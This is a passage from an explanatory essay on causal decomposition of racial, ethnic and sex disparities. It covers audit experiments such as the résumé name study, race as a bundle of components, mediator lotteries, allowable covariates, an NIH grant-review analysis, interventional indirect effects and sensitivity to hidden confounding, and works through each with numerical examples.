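| Mean rating of Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

The all-else-equal effect of a Hispanic candidate is −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03), and the within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Hispanic candidates, provided the candidates speak as Hispanic candidates typically do.

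We can split the within-race effect the same way as the pay gap. Giving the Anglo candidates the Hispanic candidates' accents adds 0.79 × 0.14, or about 0.11. Changing the stated ethnicity then subtracts about 0.01. So the whole effect comes from the accent, and these voters like a native accent just as much in an Anglo candidate. "A preference for native-accented Spanish" would describe the ratings more directly than "a preference for Hispanic candidates", unless we count the accent as part of being Hispanic.

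The finding of no all-else-equal effect is also limited, because this comparison leaves out the English speeches. When the candidates spoke only English, Zárate and colleagues did find a preference for the Hispanic candidate.

Both parts of this split are causal because the experiment randomized ethnicity and accent. But the 0.11 is an effect of accents on voters, with the different accent distributions used only as weights. The experiment does not show that being Hispanic causes anyone's accent. Disparities in pay and health spending are even harder to interpret causally, because they result from many people's decisions over many years and nobody randomized the mediators. Leavitt leaves extending the method to observational studies for future work.

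### What a pathway component can be on each view

The descriptive reading is compatible with all of these positions. They differ on what else the 4.0 that "runs through" degrees in the pay example could mean. Even on the most permissive view, the 4.0 can be read as an effect of the attribute only if the previous section's assumptions about confounding hold.

| Position | Is there an effect of race or sex? | What the 4.0 could be |
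|---|---|---|
| Holland | No | An association, or the effect of giving people degrees |
| Pearl | Yes, once the causal model is specified | An indirect effect, if the model is right |
| Glymour and Glymour | Yes, as a comparison of populations under stated assignments | An indirect effect, with an added rule for combining the two populations |
| Hu and Kohler-Hausmann | Not one that a causal model can isolate | Not an indirect effect if education is part of the attribute |
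| Mossé and colleagues | Yes, if different ways of changing the attribute have similar effects | An indirect effect only if education is not part of the attribute |
| Leavitt | Yes, several, all on a decision-maker | The effect on an employer of seeing more degrees, if a study randomized what employers saw |

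## Changing perceived race or one component of race

Holland's argument assumes that no experimenter could give the same person a different race or sex. But an experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race, and perhaps one component of race itself. Whether this helps with a pathway decomposition depends largely on when the change happens, because a mediator has to come after the change.

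### The moment of perception

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of perceived race or sex instead of the actual trait. The treatment then begins when a decision-maker first perceives a person's race.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, changed perceived race by changing the names on résumés. They sent nearly 5,000 made-up résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002 (Chicago Booth, *Racial Bias in Hiring*). Each advertisement usually got two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, one résumé, chosen at random, got a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other got a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the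 names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago did not readily associate with the expected race. Employers who phoned reached a voicemail greeting recorded by someone whose race and gender matched the name (NBER, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*).

Résumés with White-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15. A White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Among résumés with White-sounding names, stronger ones got nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, but the increase was smaller for Black-sounding names.

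The racial gap in callbacks was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes. Federal contractors and self-described "Equal Opportunity Employers" did not treat Black-sounding names any more favourably than other employers did. In Chicago, the gap was slightly smaller among employers in neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

Changing the name on an application cannot change the applicant's past schooling, so schooling is a background characteristic here, like age. It has the same value under either name, M(1) = M(0), and the natural indirect effect of perceived race through schooling is therefore zero by construction, however much race affected the applicant's schooling earlier in life.

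In a made-up case, an employer considers only the name and the degree on a résumé, and calls back these percentages of applicants:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding name | 6 | 10 |
| White-sounding name | 8 | 16 |

Suppose that 40% of the real Black applicants and 70% of the real White applicants have degrees, and that their names signal their race. The callback rates are then 7.6% and 13.6%, a gap of 6 points. Giving Black applicants the White applicants' share of degrees would close 1.2 points of the gap and leave 4.8.

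In an experiment where half the résumés list degrees, a White-sounding name would add 4 points on average. If we reweight the results so that 70% of résumés have degrees, the effect is 4.8, the same as the direct part of the decomposition. The direct part is therefore causal here, as an effect of perceived race on this employer. If degrees were also randomized, a degree would add 4 points to a résumé with a Black-sounding name, which accounts for the 1.2 (0.3 × 4). But that is an effect of degrees on the employer, and does not show that race affected who got a degree.

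Taking schooling as given is partly a moral and legal choice. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, says the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before the moment of perception. The law usually excuses employers for discrimination by earlier schools. But if a university's female students are less interested in sports, stereotyping probably shaped those interests, so we may not want the university to spend less on women's sports for that reason. We then cannot adjust for interest in sports as a background characteristic, and ignorability is harder to defend with fewer covariates.

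We could treat later schooling as a mediator by starting with a first-grade teacher's perception of a pupil's race, but only for the effect of that teacher's perception. A lifetime pathway involves many teachers, landlords, doctors and police officers, who first perceive the person at different times. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, limits the approach to specific decision-makers, such as a jury or one firm. He thinks it fails for "the public" or all American employers, and gives the effect of gender on salaries nationwide as an example of what it cannot estimate.

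### Names as signals of race

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects to replacing race with perceived race in causal models. Race may affect hiring both directly and through qualifications, but the employer's perception now did not produce the qualifications the applicant already had. He suggests keeping race in the model and treating the applicant's name as a signal of it. Names track race outside the experiment, but the experimenter gives a Black applicant the name they would have had if their race were different, without changing their race, and sees whether the hiring outcome changes.

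Weinberger compares this to art. We can't turn a forgery into an original, but we can test whether authenticity affects price by listing an original as a forgery. Buyers care about authenticity, even though we changed only the listing. Similarly, he takes the effect in the résumé experiment to be an effect of race, which studies using other signals of race could also detect. For example, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial make-up of traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police can't see a driver's race in the dark.

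This makes it more plausible that the direct part is about race, but the experiment still doesn't cover the pathway through schooling. The interpretation also depends on the signal conveying little besides race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effects of how a name sounds. If employers think that someone called Lakisha probably grew up poor, part of the effect is due to social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with data on the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between social background and callbacks. They also argue that class cannot easily explain why a better address helped Black-sounding names no more than White-sounding ones. These checks make a pure class explanation less likely, although employers' beliefs about a name may not match the birth records. Weinberger concedes that his method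 cannot separate race from class, because choosing a signal requires already having a way to distinguish them.

The problem is worse when people meet in person. Weinberger describes a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, repeating their words and gestures from a 2016 presidential debate. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have him smile less, but other gestures would then need to change too. Weinberger accepts that once the list of signals is open-ended, the effect of gender no longer has a clear causal meaning.

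In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further, arguing that perceiving someone's race is often not separate from perceiving other features relevant to a decision, so trying to separate their effects is a mistake. In the callback example, a degree adds 8 points under a White-sounding name but only 4 under a Black-sounding one, perhaps because the employer reads the same degree differently, as with the Howard graduates earlier. If so, the experiment still gives the effect of changing the name, but it is misleading to call this the effect of race *apart from* qualifications.

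### One stick from the bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, names and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can study separately. They recommend two kinds of design. In the first, researchers expose people to a racial cue, as in the résumé experiment. In the second, they compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element, and can study influences from earlier in life.

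For example, *Beyond pigmentocracy* treats skin colour, on an 11-point scale, as the treatment and years of schooling as the outcome in Latin America. Confounding is a serious problem for such studies. *New Evidence of Skin Color Bias and Health Outcomes* notes that African Americans who stayed in the South during the Great Migration had less European ancestry, and so presumably darker skin, than those who moved north. If something about life in the South causes high blood pressure, darker skin will predict it even if skin colour has no effect. The researchers therefore compare full siblings, who usually grow up in the same region and family. Chance determines which of their parents' genes each sibling inherits, and the researchers give evidence that the genes for skin tone probably do not affect health directly.

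Siblings differ in skin tone before they start school, so skin tone could affect their pay through schooling over their lifetimes. But this would be an effect of skin tone among people with the same parents. Siblings share their parents' wealth and usually a neighbourhood, so comparing them excludes much of what separates Black and White families. The effect between siblings could therefore be small even if race has a large effect through schooling.

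The effect of one component of race may also depend on the others. In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a lecture on their approach, Wasow and Sen (2025) cite research in which skin tone explains more of the economic variation in Haiti than racial and ethnic categories do, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala. They present the approach as only a partial solution.

Others doubt that these designs change any part of race. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses the approach but suspects that it changes the conditions under which people encounter race rather than race itself or its components. Weinberger thinks a name on a résumé is a proxy for race, not part of it. Treating a name as just another component does not explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose those particular names. Skin colour is a better candidate for a component.

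### Two components that could change separately

A pathway decomposition needs one component of the attribute that works through the mediator and another that doesn't. James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed such splits in 2010, using the example of cigarettes, whose nicotine and other contents might affect the heart in different ways. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) applies the idea to attributes that nobody can assign.

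One of Suk and Lyu's cases is a question from a 2019 New York algebra exam. To solve it, pupils had to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three, which may have disadvantaged pupils who were still learning English. The attribute is whether a pupil is an English learner, and the mediator is algebra ability. Suk and Lyu split the attribute into knowledge of English words, which affects the answer directly, and understanding of lessons taught in English, which affects the answer through algebra ability. An experimenter could change the first with a short lesson on the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-", and the second by assigning a teacher who teaches mathematics in the pupil's first language.

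Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Share with strong algebra | Correct, weak algebra | Correct, strong algebra | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 40% | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Other pupils | 60% | 40% | 80% | 64% |

If English learners had the other pupils' distribution of algebra ability, 44% would answer correctly, an increase of 8 points. The remaining 20 points of the gap are the difference between pupils of equal ability. Under Suk and Lyu's approach, the 8 points are the effect of changing how well pupils understand their lessons, and the 20 points are the effect of changing their vocabulary. The arithmetic is the same as for natural effects, but this approach doesn't need a cross-world outcome, because we could, in principle, give English learners the new teacher without the vocabulary lesson and see whether 44% answer correctly.

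To get these effects from the observed data, we must assume that:

- every English learner has the lower level of both components, and every other pupil has the higher level;
- the vocabulary lesson does not change algebra ability, and the language of teaching affects the answer only through algebra ability;
- no other component of the attribute affects the answer;
- measured covariates deal with confounding (here, socioeconomic status and immigration status), and the groups overlap.

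The second assumption could easily fail in this example. A pupil who learns mathematics in Spanish may also pick up fewer English words, so the change in teaching could make the question harder to read. The third could also fail, because English learners may be less used to American exams, and the 20 points would then include that disadvantage.

The assumption that everyone in a group has the same level of a component is even less plausible for sex. Suk and Lyu also discuss an SAT question about basketball that showed the largest difference between boys and girls on the 1987 test. They suggest that in the 1980s being a boy implied high exposure to male-dominated sports, and being a girl low exposure. But many American girls played basketball then. If 70% of boys and 30% of girls had high exposure, and nothing else differed, the gap between boys and girls would be only 40% of the effect of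 exposure. Suk and Lyu say that when people have mixed combinations of components, researchers can treat each combination as a separate treatment. Researchers would then need to measure the components instead of relying on group membership alone.

Their analysis of real data doesn't test the assumption. They used a mathematics test taken by 2,200 American adults and defined English-language background by dividing people at half the maximum vocabulary score, so the attribute and its component were identical by construction. For two questions that expressed numbers as words, such as "dozen", they found an effect of vocabulary after adjusting for ability, income and college education. This may well be a real effect, but it doesn't show that we can split an attribute such as race into components of this kind.

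### Changing appearance, family and culture together

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, consider a much larger change. On their stronger interpretation, the effect of race is the joint effect of a person's physical appearance, their parents' appearance, their genetic background and their cultural context. They call it stronger because it requires stronger assumptions about whether someone could hypothetically change all of these and whether researchers could adequately control for confounding. Benmarhnia and colleagues quote them as calling such interventions "at least somewhat more conceivable" than changing race itself.

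This change would have to begin by conception, so later schooling, income and neighbourhood could all be mediators. Its effect also includes some differences between families, which a comparison of skin tone between siblings would exclude. But it is unclear whether the change would affect the family's wealth. If the parents had looked different since their own childhood, they might have earned more and lived elsewhere, so family wealth would be a consequence of the change. If only the child's life changes, from conception onwards, family wealth is a background condition, and the effect leaves out any poverty that earlier discrimination caused. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, likewise stress that the causal interpretation of a race coefficient depends on whether researchers control for early-life or later-life socioeconomic status.

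"Cultural context" is also vague, since it could mean language, religion or the norms of a neighbourhood. Even if we specified all four parts, we would have only a total effect. To split it into pathways, we would still need to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding of the mediator and the outcome, and that the other conditions for natural effects hold.

VanderWeele and Robinson discuss these challenges to their own proposal, at least in general terms, and do not rely on it. In the *Rejoinder*, they say they wanted a causal interpretation that does not involve altering race. Their weaker interpretation provides one by changing only the mediator. In a statistics blog exchange, *Adan Becerra writes to Tyler VanderWeele* (2019), VanderWeele wrote more bluntly that an analysis with race as the exposure should not be interpreted causally with respect to race.

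### What this means for the pay gap

In the earlier pay example, 4.0 of the gap ran through degrees and 5.2 did not. If the intervention changes employers' perceptions of race, the part of the 5.2 that comes from employers treating equally qualified applicants differently could be read as an effect of perceived race. Pay differences due to family connections or unmeasured skills could not be read that way, and neither could the 4.0.

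Changing skin tone alone could produce an effect through degrees, but there is no reason to expect it to equal 4.0. Both parts of the decomposition could have a causal meaning if race had two separable components, such as how schools and colleges treat members of a group and how employers treat them. The 4.0 would then be the effect of giving group 0 the treatment that group 1 gets from schools. This requires that everyone in a group receive the same treatment, and that better treatment at school raise pay only through degrees, not through useful contacts. Suk and Lyu propose extending their method to group disparities but have not yet done so.

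The 4.0 and the 5.2 could be effects of something close to race as a whole only under VanderWeele and Robinson's joint change. Researchers are less able to specify that change than any of the others.

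## Intervening on the mediator instead of the attribute

VanderWeele and Robinson's weaker interpretation applies, for example, to a regression of adult health on race that also adjusts for early-life socioeconomic status. Under certain assumptions, they interpret the race coefficient as the health inequality that would remain if the racial groups had the same distribution of early-life socioeconomic status. Park, of the University of California, Riverside, credits them with being the first to focus on observed disparities instead of the effects of race or gender. The methods that followed are called causal decomposition analysis.

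### A lottery for the mediator

In these methods the group is only a label. We use it to sort people and to decide whose mediator distribution to copy.

Suppose we give each member of group 0 a mediator value drawn at random from group 1. In the pay example, this would be a lottery in which 60% of the tickets award a degree, and the ticket overrides whatever the person would otherwise have done. Let M* be the value on the ticket, and let Y(m) be the outcome a person would have with mediator value m. Then:

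Disparity reduction = E[Y(M*) | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 0]

Disparity remaining = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(M*) | A = 0]

The two components add up to the observed gap. Neither contains M(1), so we don't have to say how much schooling a Black woman would have had if she had been White.

We can compute the new mean from observed data in three steps. Among members of group 0 with covariates x, whose tickets come from members of group 1 with the same covariates, it is

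Σₘ E[Y(m) | A = 0, x] · P(m | A = 1, x),

because a random ticket has nothing to do with how a person would fare at each mediator value. If M is ignorable given group and covariates, people in group 0 who actually have the value m are representative of everyone in group 0 with the same x. We can therefore replace E[Y(m) | A = 0, x] with E[Y(m) | A = 0, M = m, x]. For those people Y(m) is simply the outcome we observe, so we get

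Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, m, x] · P(m | A = 1, x).

This is the replacement formula from the distributional decomposition. Reading it causally requires ignorability of M only, and only within group 0, because nobody in group 1 is given a different mediator value. Group 0 must also include people with every mediator value the lottery assigns. We no longer need a well-defined change in A or ignorability of A, which is why the mediator reading held in both the tuition world and the admissions world.

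It also no longer matters if A affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, as race affects neighbourhood in the earlier example. We only need to measure neighbourhood and use it correctly in the analysis.

### A confounder that differs between the groups

Using it correctly takes some care, because there is more than one way to adjust for such a confounder. Suppose the pay example has a confounder, namely whether a person comes from a wealthy family:

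| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| From a wealthy family | 20% | 60% |
| Share with a degree, wealthy families | 60% | 80% |
| Share with a degree, other families | 10% | 30% |
| Pay with no degree and no family wealth | 9 | 11 |
| Added by family wealth | 10 | 10 |
| Added by a degree | 5 | 7 |

These figures reproduce the original table. In group 0, for example, 20% have degrees, and mean pay is 10 without a degree and 20 with one. But half of this pay difference arises because graduates more often come from wealthy families.

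If we raise group 0's share of degrees to 60% by a lottery open to everyone, its mean becomes 9 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 14. The disparity reduction is 2.0, not 4.0. The formula is

Σₓ P(x | A = 0) · Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, m, x] · P(m | A = 1).

The outcome term includes family wealth, x, so that we don't mistake its effect for that of a degree. The last term does not include x because everyone has the same chance of getting a degree. Group 0 also keeps its own distribution of family wealth.

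We could instead hold a separate lottery for each kind of family, replacing P(m | A = 1) with P(m | A = 1, x). Members of group 0 from wealthy families would then get degrees 80% of the time and those from other families 30% of the time. Since few members of group 0 come from wealthy families, only 40% of the group would get a degree. Mean pay would be 13, and the disparity reduction would be 1.0.

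Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, compare these options using wage data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed Americans since 1979. They use Armed Forces Qualifying Test scores as a proxy for educational attainment. The confounders are the mother's schooling, household income and poverty in childhood. Among men in their forties, the typical hourly wage was about a third lower for Black men than for White men, a gap of −0.41 in log wages.

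| What is equal after the intervention | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood socioeconomic status | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Test scores, across the whole groups | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |
| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |

The 65% and the 66% are shares of different gaps. Equalizing scores only among men with the same childhood status starts from a gap of −0.30, which already excludes differences in childhood status. In the linear model, this intervention would leave a raw gap of about −0.22, because boys from poor families would still get the scores typical of poor White boys. Jackson and VanderWeele object to this intervention as a policy target for that reason.

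Their formula for equalizing scores across the whole groups is

(γ₁ − θ₁) + (1 − θ₂/γ₂) · (φ₁ − γ₁).

Here φ₁ is the wage gap without adjustment for childhood status, γ₁ is the gap after that adjustment, and θ₁ is the gap after also adjusting for test scores. The coefficient on childhood status is γ₂ before adjusting for test scores and θ₂ afterwards. The formula adds the reduction in the gap among men of the same childhood status to the part of the gap that childhood status accounts for through test scores.

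The 66% estimate is quite uncertain, because the remaining gap has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.06. Jackson and VanderWeele also acknowledge that unmeasured features of family background, such as parents' occupations, may confound the result.

### Which differences are fair

Both 2.0 and 1.0 are correct causal answers in the pay example. Which one a researcher should report depends on whether it is acceptable for people from wealthy families to get more degrees. The lottery should depend on family wealth if that is acceptable, and not otherwise.

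John Jackson made the choice of "allowable" covariates part of the method in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019; journal version 2021). A covariate is allowable if the researcher considers differences that follow from it fair. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* explains that the researcher makes this choice twice, once when defining the disparity in the outcome and once when defining the disparity in the mediator.

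Suppose doctors step up treatment for hypertension less often for Black patients than for White patients. It may seem fair for treatment to depend on blood pressure and kidney function, so we would draw each Black patient's treatment from White patients with similar readings. It may seem unfair for treatment to depend on insurance, so the draw ignores insurance. But insurance can still affect both treatment and later health, so we have to adjust for it when predicting the outcome. With q for the allowable covariates and n for the other confounders, the new mean is

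Σ P(q, n | A = 0) · Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, m, q, n] · P(m | A = 1, q),

where the outer sum runs over all combinations of q and n. For a disparity in the outcome that is standardized by age, we would also weight both groups to the same ages.

Researchers cannot determine from the data which covariates are allowable. In Yu and Elwert's example of mortgages and home ownership, one could ask about racial differences in mortgages among people with the same credit score. Someone who thinks that credit scores carry forward past discrimination would not want to hold them fixed, and would probably get a larger disparity reduction. Two researchers who agree on every causal assumption can therefore report different disparity reductions.

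The same judgement is implicit in older decompositions. For example, Ou and colleagues standardized for family poverty, which in effect treats spending differences that follow from poverty as fair.

### Selecting grant proposals for discussion

*Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, published by Shreya Prakash, Carole Lee and Elena Erosheva in October 2026, applies the method to peer review. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give each application for its main research grant a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. A panel then discusses roughly half of the applications, mostly those with the best scores, and the rest have no realistic chance of funding. Earlier research found that the choice of which applications to discuss contributes more than any other step to the funding gap between Black and White scientists.

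The data cover applications from 2014 to 2016, including all those from Black applicants with complete demographic information and a sample of those from White applicants. Panels discussed 56.4% of the White applicants' proposals and 43.9% of the Black applicants'. Prakash and colleagues put the gap at 12.3 percentage points, although these rates differ by 12.5.

They consider four hypothetical interventions. Each gives Black applicants the White applicants' distribution of one of the following:

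- the preliminary overall score;
- the type of application and whether it was a resubmission;
- the applicant's degree, career stage and institution's level of funding;
- the scientific area of the review and the NIH institute that handled the application.

For the first three, they draw the new values from White applicants of the same gender and ethnicity whose applications went to the same review group and institute, so they treat differences between fields as allowable.

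Equalizing the preliminary scores leaves a gap of only 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.9. The other interventions hardly change the gap, even though the groups differ a lot on some of the characteristics they equalize. For example, the share of experienced investigators was 15.7 percentage points higher among White applicants.

A panel discusses a fixed share of its applications, so a better score for one applicant can take a place from another. Prakash and colleagues allow for this by holding each review group's discussion rate at its actual level. But as printed, their formula for the remaining disparity compares Black applicants' new rate with White applicants' old rate, even though some White applicants would have to lose their places. The error should be small in the full pool of applications, where Black applicants are a much smaller share than in the sample.

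The result for preliminary scores is not very surprising, since NIH uses those scores to choose which applications to discuss. Prakash and colleagues reply that panels can rescue a poorly scored application, so the gap might have arisen there. The finding makes that unlikely, which leaves the question of why the scores differ. Experiments on this have had mixed results. In one, removing applicants' names and other identifying details halved the difference in mean scores between Black and White applicants. In another, researchers changed the names on otherwise identical applications and found little or no difference in scores.

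Prakash and colleagues note that an unrecorded aspect of a proposal's quality might influence both its score and the panel's decision, which would violate ignorability. They also have no data on publication records or mentoring networks, which other studies have linked to the funding gap. They add that applicants who withheld demographic information may differ from those in the data.

### Who is treated and who gains

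Handing out a mediator at random can change more than how many people have it. Yu and Elwert object that it also changes *which* people have it, and that the disparity reduction mixes the two changes together. They propose four parts instead. Let M = 1 if a person gets some treatment, such as a drug or a college degree, and let the person's gain be τ = Y(1) − Y(0). With P₁ and P₀ for the shares treated in the two groups, and other subscripts also marking the group, the parts are:

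- Baseline: E₁[Y(0)] − E₀[Y(0)], the gap if nobody were treated.
- Prevalence: E₀[τ] · (P₁ − P₀), the part due to different rates of treatment.
- Effect: P₁ · (E₁[τ] − E₀[τ]), the part due to different average gains.
- Selection: Cov₁(M, τ) − Cov₀(M, τ), the part due to differences in who gets treated.

The covariance Cov(M, τ) measures how much more a group gains on average than it would if the same number of its members got the treatment at random. It is positive if people who would gain more are more likely to get treated.

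In the pay example with family wealth, the baseline part is 6.0, the prevalence part 2.0 and the effect part 1.2. The selection part is zero because a degree adds the same amount for everyone within a group.

Selection can also produce a gap by itself. Suppose half of each group gets a drug. In both groups, the drug adds 2 points of health for half the people and nothing for the rest, and everyone has the same health without it. Doctors treating group 1 give the drug to exactly those who benefit, so the average gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Doctors treating group 0 give it out at random, so only a quarter of the group both takes the drug and benefits, and the average gain is 0.5. The resulting gap of 0.5 is due entirely to selection. A lottery that gives group 0 the drug at group 1's rate would leave group 0's average health unchanged, so the disparity reduction is 0 and the whole gap counts as disparity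 remaining.

Now suppose doctors in both groups choose patients equally well, so that there is no gap. The same lottery would take the drug away from some patients in group 0 who need it and give it to others who don't. The group's average gain would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the disparity reduction would be −0.5 even though the groups already had the same rate of treatment. In general, as Yu and Elwert show for a lottery open to the whole group,

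disparity reduction = prevalence part − Cov₀(M, τ).

Part of this problem goes away if medical need is an allowable covariate. We would then draw each patient's treatment at random from the treatments given to patients with the same need, and the random draw would no longer undo the doctors' choices. This works only if the data record what the doctors knew. Yu and Elwert's estimates require ignorability of the treatment, so they too depend on good data about need.

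Their four parts also have an interventional meaning. We first reassign the treatment at random within each group, which removes the selection part. We then raise group 0's rate of treatment to that of group 1, and finally withdraw the treatment from everyone. In the drug example, the first step closes the gap by lowering group 1's average gain from 1 to 0.5. Teaching group 0's doctors to pick the right patients would instead close it by raising group 0's average gain to 1, and almost everyone would prefer that. The selection part is more useful for explaining a gap than for deciding what to do about it.

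Yu and Elwert apply the method to the income gap between adults whose parents had high and low incomes, with college graduation as the treatment. They find that selection into college contributes to the gap. They suggest that if this contribution is positive, inexpensive information about college might help poorer students choose better.

### What would it mean to change the mediator?

Causal decomposition analysis does not require us to say what it means to change a person's race, but the same question arises for the mediator, and the answer can greatly change the results. Jackson and VanderWeele estimate that equalizing test scores would close 66% of the wage gap, while equalizing years of education would close only 27%. For incarceration, the figures are 65% and 13%. Both count as interventions on education, but a school board could not carry out either one, because nobody can assign test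 scores directly, and a year of education can be good or bad.

Socioeconomic status, as Ou and colleagues measure it, is even harder to intervene on, because no single action sets income, education and employment together. A cash transfer, a job offer and a degree at age 45 would each bring a poor adult closer to White adults' average status, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on medical spending.

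They estimate that giving Hispanic adults White adults' distribution of health status would have raised typical spending in 2016 by 37.8% on their logarithmic scale. Read literally as a change in health, this would seem to mean giving people more illness. A screening programme that found existing disease among Hispanic adults could also produce the new distribution without making anyone sicker, since White adults may have more recorded disease partly because doctors diagnose more of it. These are very different interventions, even though causing a person's diabetes and diagnosing it would lead to the same survey entry.

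Perceived discrimination has a similar problem. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) illustrates its methods with a survey of midlife Americans in which perceived discrimination and education are possible mediators. A Black woman and a White man who both report that others "sometimes" treat them unfairly may mean very different events, so giving one group the other's answers might not give it the same experiences. An employer could also lower the reported level by treating people better or by hiding the unfair treatment from them. The order of the two mediators is also unclear, since discrimination at school can cut an education short, and education may change what people recognize as discrimination.

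In all these cases Y(m) has no single value, just as Y(1, m) had none for race. The estimate averages over the ways members of group 0 currently come to have the value m. For degrees, it predicts the result of a programme whose new graduates resemble the existing ones in where and when they studied. A programme that creates graduates in some other way could have a different result.

Defenders can reply that these mediators are still easier to change than race. A government can, for example, extend a particular insurance plan to particular people. For vaguer mediators, the method may still help researchers choose where to look. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* describes its purpose as identifying "foci" for future interventions, a more modest aim than predicting what a policy would do.

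We can also start from an actual programme and estimate its effect on the gap. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* proposes methods for this, prompted by the design of the RICH LIFE Project trial. We estimate each racial group's average outcome with and without the programme, then compare the gaps. If a programme raised the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 60% to 68% among White patients and from 50% to 64% among Black patients, it would reduce the gap from 10 points to 4. We would know what the intervention was, but not which mediator reduced the gap.

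Prakash and colleagues simulate a change that NIH made in January 2025 to reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers no longer score the applicant and the research environment separately from 1 to 9, and instead say only whether the two together are appropriate or have gaps. The simulation converts the old scores into yes-or-no ratings at various cut-offs. The racial gap in discussion hardly changes if reviewers form their overall scores as NIH's documents describe, but it may change slightly if they settle on an overall score before they judge the proposal's methods. The rule is much clearer than "equalize the scores", but the simulation still depends on assumptions about how reviewers would respond to it.

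### A non-zero effect that reaches nobody

Random draws are also popular in ordinary mediation analysis, where the exposure can be changed. An interventional indirect effect compares two lotteries:

E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))],

where G(1) is a random draw from the mediator values that people would have under exposure, and G(0) a draw from those they would have without it. Unlike a natural effect, it does not require a person's own mediator value from another world, so researchers can estimate it under weaker assumptions.

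Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, argues that this advantage comes with a drawback. Interventional effects can fail the "sharp null criterion" Miles proposes, which requires a measure of an indirect effect to be zero whenever the exposure affects no individual through the mediator.

Suppose, for example, that children go to either school 1 or school 0. Half of them would get a degree after school 1 but not after school 0. A degree adds nothing to their pay, because they will join a family business either way. The other half would not get a degree after either school, although one would add 2 to their pay. The choice of school therefore changes nobody's pay through a degree. But if we assign degrees at random at the school 1 rate of 50%, half of the children whose pay a degree would raise receive one. They are a quarter of all the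 children, so the interventional indirect effect, which is the increase in average pay over the school 0 rate of zero, is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The lottery moves degrees from children whose education depends on the school to children whose pay depends on a degree. If we knew which child was which and held a separate lottery within each half, the effect would be zero. We can't do this if the relevant characteristic is unmeasured or affected by the exposure. Miles shows that the stronger assumptions that would restore the criterion mostly identify the natural indirect effect too. When they do, the interventional version has no clear advantage as a measure of mediation.

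*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts this criticism and, to avoid it, proposes another kind of hypothetical intervention, based on the transfer of information between variables. But the proposal still concerns an exposure with effects of its own, so it doesn't help with race.

Miles's result is compatible with the mediator reading. If a government held the degree lottery, average pay would rise by 0.5, and a disparity reduction means no more than this. But the result is a reason not to infer the attribute reading from the mediator reading. Even if race could be changed and nothing confounded it, the disparity reduction could be 0.5 while race affected no one's pay through degrees.

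### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

The mediator reading still depends on ignorability of M, which nobody can verify from the data. In 2017 Jackson and VanderWeele called for sensitivity analyses, which measure how much an unmeasured confounder could change the estimate. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* develops one, and *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition*, a 2022 talk, treats the problem as omitted-variable bias. Shen and colleagues provide a version for estimates that use weighting.

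The pay example shows the basic idea. Suppose we had no data on family wealth and saw only that graduates in group 0 earn 10 more than others. Let w be the pay that some hidden advantage adds, and let δ be how much more common that advantage is among group 0's graduates than among its other members. If the advantage and the degree simply add to pay, the degree itself adds 10 − wδ. Raising the share of degrees by 40 percentage points then closes 0.4 × (10 − wδ) of the gap:

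| Pay added by the hidden advantage (w) | δ = 20 points | δ = 50 points | δ = 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
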